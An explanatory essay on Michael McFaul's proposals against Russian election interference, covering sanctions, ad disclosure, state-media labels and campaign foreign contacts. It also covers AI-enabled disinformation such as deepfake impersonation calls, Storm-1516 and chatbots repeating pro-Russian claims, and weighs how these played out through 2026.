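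The threat of sanctions over election interference has probably weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In *A U.S. Strategy to Contain and Engage Putin's Russia*, McFaul (2020) saw an opportunity for Biden to build a lasting bipartisan policy. In April 2021, Biden sanctioned 32 people and organisations over interference in the 2020 election. The United States then imposed far heavier sanctions for the war, so it has fewer left to threaten over elections.

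### Ballots and advertisements

McFaul told the Senate that sanctions alone would not deter Russia, so he also wants to make elections harder to attack. In Stanford News' *Ahead of the 2020 election, Stanford experts urge a concerted, national response*, he said there was "no greater nightmare" than a hacked computer distorting votes. His top recommendation was a paper record of every ballot. Officials can compare a sample of the paper records with the electronic count, so a hacker who alters only the software risks exposure. Fourteen states still had polling places without such a record in November 2018. This proposal has fared better than his others. Christopher Krebs, who ran the federal election-security agency in 2020, estimated that about 95 percent of that year's votes had a paper record, up from 82 percent in 2016.

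Advertising was harder to regulate. Federal law already barred foreigners from buying election advertisements, but most of the Russian ones were about issues such as immigration and policing and named no candidate. In the report's chapter on this subject, Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, and Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, propose extending the ban to foreign-funded online advertisements about major political issues in the sixty days before an election. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) would list the issues. That window is short compared with the period of Russian purchases on Facebook, which ran from June 2015 to May 2017.

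A ban also does little if nobody knows who is paying. The Honest Ads Act, a bill from Senators Mark Warner and Amy Klobuchar, would require online political advertisements to name their sponsor. A public archive would record each one's audience, price and number of views. Persily and Stamos back the bill but want four changes:

- The FEC, and not the platforms, should decide which issues count as political.
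- The archive should show where the people who saw an advertisement live, down to a small area such as a postcode. Campaigns now target lists of named individuals, and publishing the names would invade their privacy.
- The archive should group the thousands of near-identical versions that campaigns test.
- Sponsors should disclose the people behind them, such as an organisation's top five funders, so that "Americans for America" cannot hide a foreign donor.

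Persily and Stamos admit that shell companies could still defeat the last requirement. The constitutional case for disclosure is fairly strong. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld disclosure requirements by eight votes to one, a point that Campaign Legal Center's *The Bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee Rightly Recognizes the Need* also makes. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that online advertisements should meet the same sponsorship rules as television advertisements, as the reform group Issue One noted.

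Legislation stalled in Congress. On 24 July 2019, hours after Mueller testified, Senate Republicans blocked votes on several election-security bills, according to *On Senate Floor, Sen. Warner Responds to Mueller Testimony* (2019), from Senator Mark R. Warner's office. Just Security reported in *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Troubling Conclusions About US Election Infrastructure* that two of the bills blocked that week had bipartisan support in committee. In a Washington Post column on the Intelligence Committee's findings, McFaul complained that Trump and the Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, showed little sign of paying attention. The House passed the Honest Ads Act in 2021 as part of a much larger voting bill, which Senate Republicans also blocked. In December 2022 the FEC required sponsorship notices on more paid online advertisements, but it cannot create the archive without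 Congress.

In the report's chapter on disinformation, Stamos, Sergey Sanovich, Grotto and Allison Berke also asked platforms to limit the targeting of political advertisements, which would make it harder to find the small groups most receptive to a divisive message. Google restricted election advertisers to targeting by age, gender and location down to the postcode in January 2020, but Facebook refused to impose similar limits that month.

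### Russian state media and free speech

Labels address a different problem: viewers may not realise that RT and Sputnik belong to the Russian state. In 2017 the Justice Department made both register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires those who act for foreign principals to disclose it. Persily, Megan Metzger and Zachary Krowitz would also require registered outlets to identify themselves on every broadcast and video, or at least in the weeks before an election. They want platforms to attach the same notice when users share the material, and to stop the outlets from advertising during those weeks.

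Platforms were already labelling Russian-funded media inconsistently. YouTube marked videos from In the NOW, an RT offshoot, as Russian-funded, while Facebook showed the same videos unmarked. After a CNN report in February 2019, Facebook banned In the NOW's page, then restored it once it disclosed its funding, and the publicity made the page more popular.

Persily, Metzger and Krowitz considered an outright ban on RT and decided against it. The First Amendment does not protect foreign governments, but it may protect Americans who want to hear them. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. A ban would also be hard to define, because most of RT's stories are true and the BBC also depends on public funding. And it would give autocracies an excuse to expel American journalists.

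McFaul's own position in 2018 was tougher than the report's. He counted media companies that the Russian state owns or controls among the proper targets for sanctions, but he did not call for blocking their broadcasts.

In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union suspended RT and Sputnik. In the United States, private companies imposed most of the restrictions. DirecTV dropped RT America, which closed within days, and YouTube blocked Russian state-funded channels worldwide. This avoided the constitutional problem, because the First Amendment restrains only the government, but it let a few companies decide what Americans could easily watch. The warning about retaliation was sound, since Russia closed the Moscow bureau of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle after German regulators stopped RT's German channel in February 2022.

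Labels have lasted less well. Facebook and Twitter began labelling state-controlled outlets in 2020, but Twitter removed its labels in April 2023, under Elon Musk. Labels on RT's own output also could not have exposed the scheme alleged in September 2024, when federal prosecutors charged two RT employees with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that paid American commentators for videos. The chapter on disinformation had warned that propagandists would get better at hiding who they were. On the day of the charges, the US government sanctioned RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, and Meta banned RT worldwide later that month.

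### Disclosing a campaign's foreign ties

McFaul wrote the report's sixth chapter, on Russia's direct approaches to candidates and their staff, with Grotto and Stamos, so its recommendations are more directly his own than most of the others. The chapter cites a count of at least 140 contacts that Trump and 18 associates had with Russians, WikiLeaks or intermediaries during the campaign and transition. Most of these contacts were legal. McFaul and his co-authors say they should not have been, but they mainly propose disclosure, so that voters can judge for themselves.

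Foreign consultants and companies that help a campaign would have to register with the FEC or face civil and criminal penalties, and candidates would have to disclose that they used them. The chapter does not ask for a ban, although Stanford News described the proposal as one. Its examples come from both parties. Trump's campaign hired the British firm Cambridge Analytica, and Clinton's campaign paid an American company, Fusion GPS, which hired the British firm Orbis to produce the Steele dossier. The chapter wrongly says that Republican candidates had hired Orbis first. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative website, had paid Fusion GPS for earlier research, but Orbis joined only after the Democrats became the client.

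McFaul, Grotto and Stamos would let candidates keep foreign investments but require them by law to publish their tax returns. Their main example is the Moscow tower that Trump's company pursued until at least June 2016 while hiding the talks from voters. Tax returns would probably not have revealed the project, because it never got beyond negotiation and so produced no income to declare. Voters would have needed a separate disclosure of deals under discussion.

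The most ambitious proposal concerns candidates' contacts with foreigners. From 2020, presidential candidates would pledge to record and publish every substantive contact with foreigners, especially foreign governments. They would also pledge not to seek compromising material on opponents from foreigners or encourage foreign governments to steal it. The pledge to publish covers only "non-incumbent" candidates, which is a serious gap. In July 2019, a month after the report appeared, Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Biden. As the incumbent, Trump would have been exempt from publishing that contact. Warner's FIRE Act, which would have required campaigns to report foreign offers of help, went further than McFaul and his co-authors recommended, but Congress did not pass it.

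The last proposal is that a president-elect's team should not meet foreign officials unless the outgoing administration approves. Requiring approval would also protect deterrence. In December 2016, Trump's incoming national security adviser, Michael Flynn, urged the Russian ambassador not to escalate in response to Obama's sanctions, and Putin then chose not to retaliate.

Publishing every contact could make innocent ones look sinister. McFaul, Grotto and Stamos recognise this danger and cite the internment of Japanese Americans and Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists as warnings. McFaul had told the Senate in 2018 that Russian diplomats must remain free to meet all kinds of Americans. But the chapter does not explain how a campaign could consult someone who needs to stay anonymous, such as a Russian dissident.

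### Stolen documents and shared warnings

The remedies for hack-and-leak are among the weakest in the report, although McFaul and Kass put great weight on the problem. Since the government can rarely stop newspapers from printing true documents, Stamos, Sanovich, Grotto and Berke ask journalists to restrain themselves, as they already do with details of suicides. Editors would consider how much coverage a leak deserves and tell readers who was behind it. Candidates would promise not to use stolen material. In one of his Post columns, McFaul also wrote that both traditional and social media organisations must prepare for Russian disinformation. In *Be prepared to fight a dangerous new wave of disinformation* (January 2020), he expected a surge during Trump's first impeachment trial, a warning he discussed on KQED's *Former Russia Ambassador Warns of Kremlin Misinformation Tactics As Senate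 Trial Begins*. By April, in *We need to start preparing for the November election — now* (2020), he thought American democracy was in more danger than at any time in living memory.

Efforts to limit the spread of hacked material have a mixed record. In October 2020 Twitter blocked a New York Post story based on emails from a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter, citing its rule against hacked material. It reversed the decision within two days, and no public evidence has shown that Russia supplied the emails. In 2024 Politico, The New York Times and The Washington Post received documents that Iranian hackers had taken from Trump's campaign. They reported the hack but did not publish the documents. An independent journalist later posted one of the files.

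Companies can act earlier if someone warns them. In *It's time to secure the 2020 election*, a March 2019 Post column apparently written with Stamos, McFaul (2019) asked intelligence agencies to declassify technical clues quickly and pass them to the platforms. The Stanford report repeats this request almost word for word and also proposes a central body through which companies would exchange warnings with each other and the government, as banks and power companies already do. Without these warnings, a network that one platform removes can continue on others. Congress would have to relax some privacy rules to allow the exchange.

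Officials could use such a channel to suppress lawful speech. The report calls on Congress to balance platforms' responsibilities with individual freedoms, and on platforms to explain removals, use human moderators and let users appeal. It covers limits on what the government may ask for in much less detail, and those limits became the central dispute. Two states and several social media users sued the Biden administration, alleging that it had pressured companies to remove posts. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing to sue, without deciding when such pressure becomes censorship.

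The second Trump administration then dismantled much of the government's side of the exchange. On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and restricted criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The federal cybersecurity agency suspended staff who worked on election disinformation and stopped funding the centre that shared threat warnings among election officials. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, saying it had helped censor Americans. In August Gabbard announced cuts to the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center.

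Research outside government had already been cut back, including at the institute McFaul then directed. Stamos founded the Stanford Internet Observatory there in 2019, and during the 2020 election its staff helped run a partnership that alerted platforms to false claims about voting. House Republicans accused the partnership of disguising government censorship and subpoenaed Stanford, and conservative activists sued. Stamos stepped down as director in 2023, and in June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that the university was winding down the observatory. Stanford denied it was closing the observatory and said its work on child safety would continue, but the observatory's research on elections ended.

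## How McFaul thinks new technology changes the threat

McFaul and Kass predicted in 2019 that disinformation would become cheaper to produce, which would make the cuts to monitoring matter more. The IRA had needed 80 to 90 people to pose as Americans. At the end of their chapter in the Stanford report, they expected other actors to join Russia because running a campaign would depend less on computing power and technical skill. It would depend more on switching quickly between strategies, writing naturally in English or another target language, and finding particular voters' psychological vulnerabilities.

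They expected three technologies to help: deepfakes, AI text generators, and better networks of bots (automated accounts). A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which AI makes a person seem to say or do something they did not. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, an early text generator, only four months before the report appeared. The forecast fills about a page and gives no dates or probabilities, so later events can support its general direction but not measure its accuracy.

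### Why a bad fake can still work

McFaul and Kass's main argument is that a fake can damage voters' trust even after it is exposed. A forged video of a candidate might look convincing at first glance and spread widely before experts show that it is fake. Viewers who hear this learn that such videos can be forged, and they become suspicious of other blurry or poorly sourced clips, including genuine ones. After enough of these episodes, voters doubt all political media and give up trying to find out what is true. A viral hoax may also drive people off the platform that carried it, leaving them with fewer sources of information. McFaul and Kass cite the backlash against YouTube videos aimed at children as an example.

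Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested part of this argument in 2020, when they showed about 2,000 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. It deceived fairly few but left many unsure whether it was real, and the unsure viewers trusted news on social media less. People who saw the full video, which reveals the trick, were less unsure than those who saw only an excerpt, but corrections outside the experiment usually arrive later and reach fewer people.

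The war in Ukraine provided evidence from outside the laboratory. In March 2022 a crude deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering, and Zelensky quickly denied it. Researchers later analysed 1,231 tweets about deepfakes in the war. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Study*, they found much unhealthy scepticism and warned that people were mislabelling authentic footage as fake. McFaul and Kass had predicted this effect. But the researchers looked only at tweets that discussed deepfakes, so they could not tell how common the reaction was among everyone else.

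Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing true reports as fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether this tactic works in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who called a real scandal misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but mostly not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may now be less effective against such false denials. The Stanford report recommends that candidates promise not to use manipulated content, but that promise would not stop them from calling genuine content manipulated.

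### The fake McFaul of 2022

In September 2022 McFaul warned on Twitter that someone with a Washington telephone number was impersonating him. He wrote that anyone who connected by video would see an AI-generated deepfake that looked and talked like him. He called it "a new Russian weapon of war", but later added that he could not confirm who the caller was. He told the news agency AFP, in a story Briefly News ran as *Russia calling?* (2023), that the impostor had appeared live in calls to many people in the Ukrainian government, speaking Russian and asking questions designed to undermine Ukraine's diplomacy and war effort.

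The likely culprits are Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, Russian pranksters who perform as Vovan and Lexus. Proofpoint, an American security firm, describes their methods in *Don’t Answer That! Russia-Aligned TA499 Beleaguers Targets with Video Call Requests* (2023), which does not mention McFaul. The firm attributed the calls to the pair with "high confidence" in a statement to AFP. It said they had used McFaul's identity for a time to try to reach senior officials, and that the number he published appeared in its data on one of their known campaigns. The matching number makes the attribution fairly strong, although McFaul is the only public source for what the caller said.

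Vovan and Lexus usually begin with an email. In 2022 they claimed to be writing from Ukraine's embassy in Washington or on behalf of Ukraine's prime minister, and invited politicians, executives and celebrities to a call. The emails contained no malware. During the call, they let the target talk and echoed the target's answers to keep the conversation going. Once they had a useful statement, they turned the call into a farce. They then posted edited recordings on YouTube and its Russian equivalent, Rutube. This method gets new statements from the target, whereas state media in 2012 spliced together words McFaul had already said.

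Whether the fake McFaul was a deepfake is much less certain. Proofpoint found that the pair used "extensive makeup" in their wider campaign and apparently did not alter their voices. They relied on surprise and on the target not knowing the person they were impersonating. Dark Reading's *Russian Influence Duo Targets Politicians, CEOs for Embarrassing Video Calls* says they probably used deepfake technology as well, but gives no technical evidence. One of its examples is a series of 2021 calls in which Stolyarov posed as Leonid Volkov, an ally of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

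The pair had already disputed that example. In The Verge's *‘Deepfake’ that supposedly fooled European politicians was just a look-alike, say pranksters* (2021), Stolyarov said he needed only "some brushes and some colors" to resemble Volkov. The politicians he fooled had blamed AI, and so had Volkov, who wrote "Welcome to the deep-fake era" above a picture of the supposed fake. According to the pranksters, that picture came from a real video of Volkov. If so, fear of deepfakes had led Volkov to call a real image of himself fake, much as McFaul and Kass had predicted, even though no one had made a deepfake.

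Both sides have a stake in which account people believe. As The Verge pointed out, falling for advanced AI is less embarrassing than falling for a man in makeup. The pranksters want their targets to look gullible.

A similar case three months before McFaul's warning also appears to have used simpler technology than it first seemed to. In June 2022 someone posing as Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, held video calls with the mayors of several European capitals. He asked Berlin's mayor, Franziska Giffey, to send young Ukrainian men back to the war, according to Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022). Vovan and Lexus claimed responsibility. Many reports called it a deepfake, but the German television programme Kontraste matched the images to a real interview with Klitschko, which suggests the callers had re-edited genuine footage.

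A lookalike in makeup might have had more trouble fooling people in McFaul's case. He told an audience at UCLA in 2026 that his programme at Stanford had been training Ukrainian leaders for 25 years, so some officials in Kyiv knew him personally. Re-edited footage could still have worked, and nobody has published a recording or a forensic analysis that would settle the question.

McFaul's phrase "Russian weapon of war" also suggests that the state was behind the calls. Proofpoint says it does not know how much official support the pair receive, but one of its managers told Dark Reading that they were probably "state encouraged". An analyst at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told AFP that their choice of targets since the invasion indicated "probable cooperation" with the government. The pair deny any links to the security services.

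The state has rewarded them. According to EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's monitor of Russian disinformation, they got a programme in 2016 on NTV, the channel whose crews had followed McFaul around Moscow. Channel One, which had broadcast Mikhail Leontiev's attack on him, began featuring them after the 2022 invasion, and in 2024 the state awarded them the Order of Friendship. These rewards show that the Kremlin likes their work, but not that it ordered the McFaul calls.

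Live deepfakes have since become a real problem. In September 2024, someone who looked and sounded like Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, spoke by video to Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The State Department confirmed that the caller was an impostor using a deepfake, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Deepfake caller posing as Ukraine's ex-foreign minister talks to US senator*. Cardin became suspicious because the caller asked politically charged questions about the coming election and pressed him on missile strikes inside Russia.

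Odd questions had also exposed the fake Klitschko. Giffey's office became suspicious when he asked for the return of young men, and Budapest's mayor wrote on Facebook that he had ended a similar call after "several strange, suspiciously provocative questions", as Fortune (2022) reported. Better video would not have made the questions less suspicious, because the calls were meant to get politicians to say something damaging. An impostor who asked for less could be harder to catch.

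Low-tech methods still work. In March 2026, the Russian pranksters Vovan and Lexus posed as advisers to Germany's chancellor in a call with the exiled Iranian opposition figure Reza Pahlavi. EUvsDisinfo reports that Lexus wore a fake moustache and called himself Adolf.

### McFaul's later remarks on AI

McFaul's more recent public work adds little to the 2019 forecast. His book *Autocrats vs. Democrats* came out in October 2025, but he said at UCLA that he had written 99 percent of it before Trump's re-election in November 2024, so it is unlikely to contain his views on the latest AI systems. When he spoke about the book in spring 2026, he mentioned AI only as a field, like critical minerals, in which democracies should build stronger institutions together.

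In that talk, he said Putin was spending heavily to spread illiberal nationalism, "including on your phones right now", and that Russians were still targeting him with "cyber stuff all the time". He did not say whether AI played a part in either. None of the twelve posts that McFaul (2026) listed on his Substack between 23 June and 29 July has a title about AI or disinformation. These sources do not show whether he still holds the views he and Kass set out in 2019.

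### Storm-1516

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that has spread fabricated stories since 2023. It is a better test of the 2019 forecast than the prank calls, because researchers have studied how it uses AI. A typical story starts with a supposed whistleblower making an accusation in a video on an obscure channel. Small news sites repeat the accusation, sometimes for money. Fake American news sites then pick it up, and influencers cite those sites to much larger audiences, so the story appears to have several independent sources.

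In late 2023 one of these sites, DC Weekly, helped spread a false story that associates of Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million. The claim reached Congress during its debate over aid to Ukraine. Senator Thom Tillis said the idea of aid money paying for yachts had come up in a meeting between senators and Zelensky.

Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson University used DC Weekly to study what AI adds to propaganda. *Generative propaganda* (2025), published in PNAS Nexus, reported that the site switched in September 2023 from copying other outlets' articles to rewriting them with an OpenAI language model. The researchers found that the site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and that American readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

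This is good evidence that AI increases volume, though other things at the site may have changed at the same time. It is weaker evidence about persuasion. The articles written with AI were as persuasive as the older ones, but the older ones may not have persuaded many people. Much of the rewritten material was also ordinary news, used mainly to make the site look real enough to carry the planted stories.

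In a Stanford experiment with 8,221 Americans, Josh Goldstein, Alex Stamos and colleagues tested articles from real covert campaigns and versions written by GPT-3 (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). Among people who had not read an article, about 24 percent agreed with its claim, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 44 percent of those who read the AI version. Stamos had co-written several chapters of the Stanford report, and these results support its forecast that machines would soon write usable propaganda.

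The experiment measured agreement right after people read an article the researchers gave them. Outside a survey, most people never see the article, and those who do often agree with it already. For example, Eady and colleagues found that strong Republicans saw far more of the IRA's tweets in 2016 than anyone else did. AI makes it cheap to produce many articles, but it is still hard to get undecided voters to read them.

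Storm-1516's fakes sometimes reach large audiences. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted almost 56 million views of five false Storm-1516 stories about France between December 2024 and March 2025. Like the IRA's impression counts, this figure does not show how many people saw the stories or whether anyone changed their mind.

Some of the operation's best-known fakes in the 2024 American election used actors. In October a video seemed to show a man in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots cast for Trump. County officials called it a fake within hours, and the FBI and two other federal agencies blamed Russia the next day. The video fits McFaul and Kass's prediction that future operations would attack confidence in the voting, but it did not depend on the technology they expected. After the cuts of 2025, it will be harder for federal agencies to identify the source of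 a fake so quickly.

McFaul and Kass thought of AI as a tool for writing propaganda and did not consider that voters might ask it for the news. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) noted that millions of people were using chatbots to look up election information by the 2026 midterm campaign. This gives propagandists a reason to publish articles that hardly anyone will read, because chatbots may repeat their claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from Pravda, a large network of pro-Russian websites, in a third of their answers to NewsGuard's test questions.

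Maxim Alyukov and colleagues ran a different test later that year and found such claims in only about 5 percent of answers. They concluded that chatbots cite the network mainly when reputable outlets have written little on a subject. If they are right, a chatbot should be fairly reliable on a well-covered question about a presidential candidate, but more likely to make mistakes on a new rumour about ballots in one county that local reporters have not had time to check.
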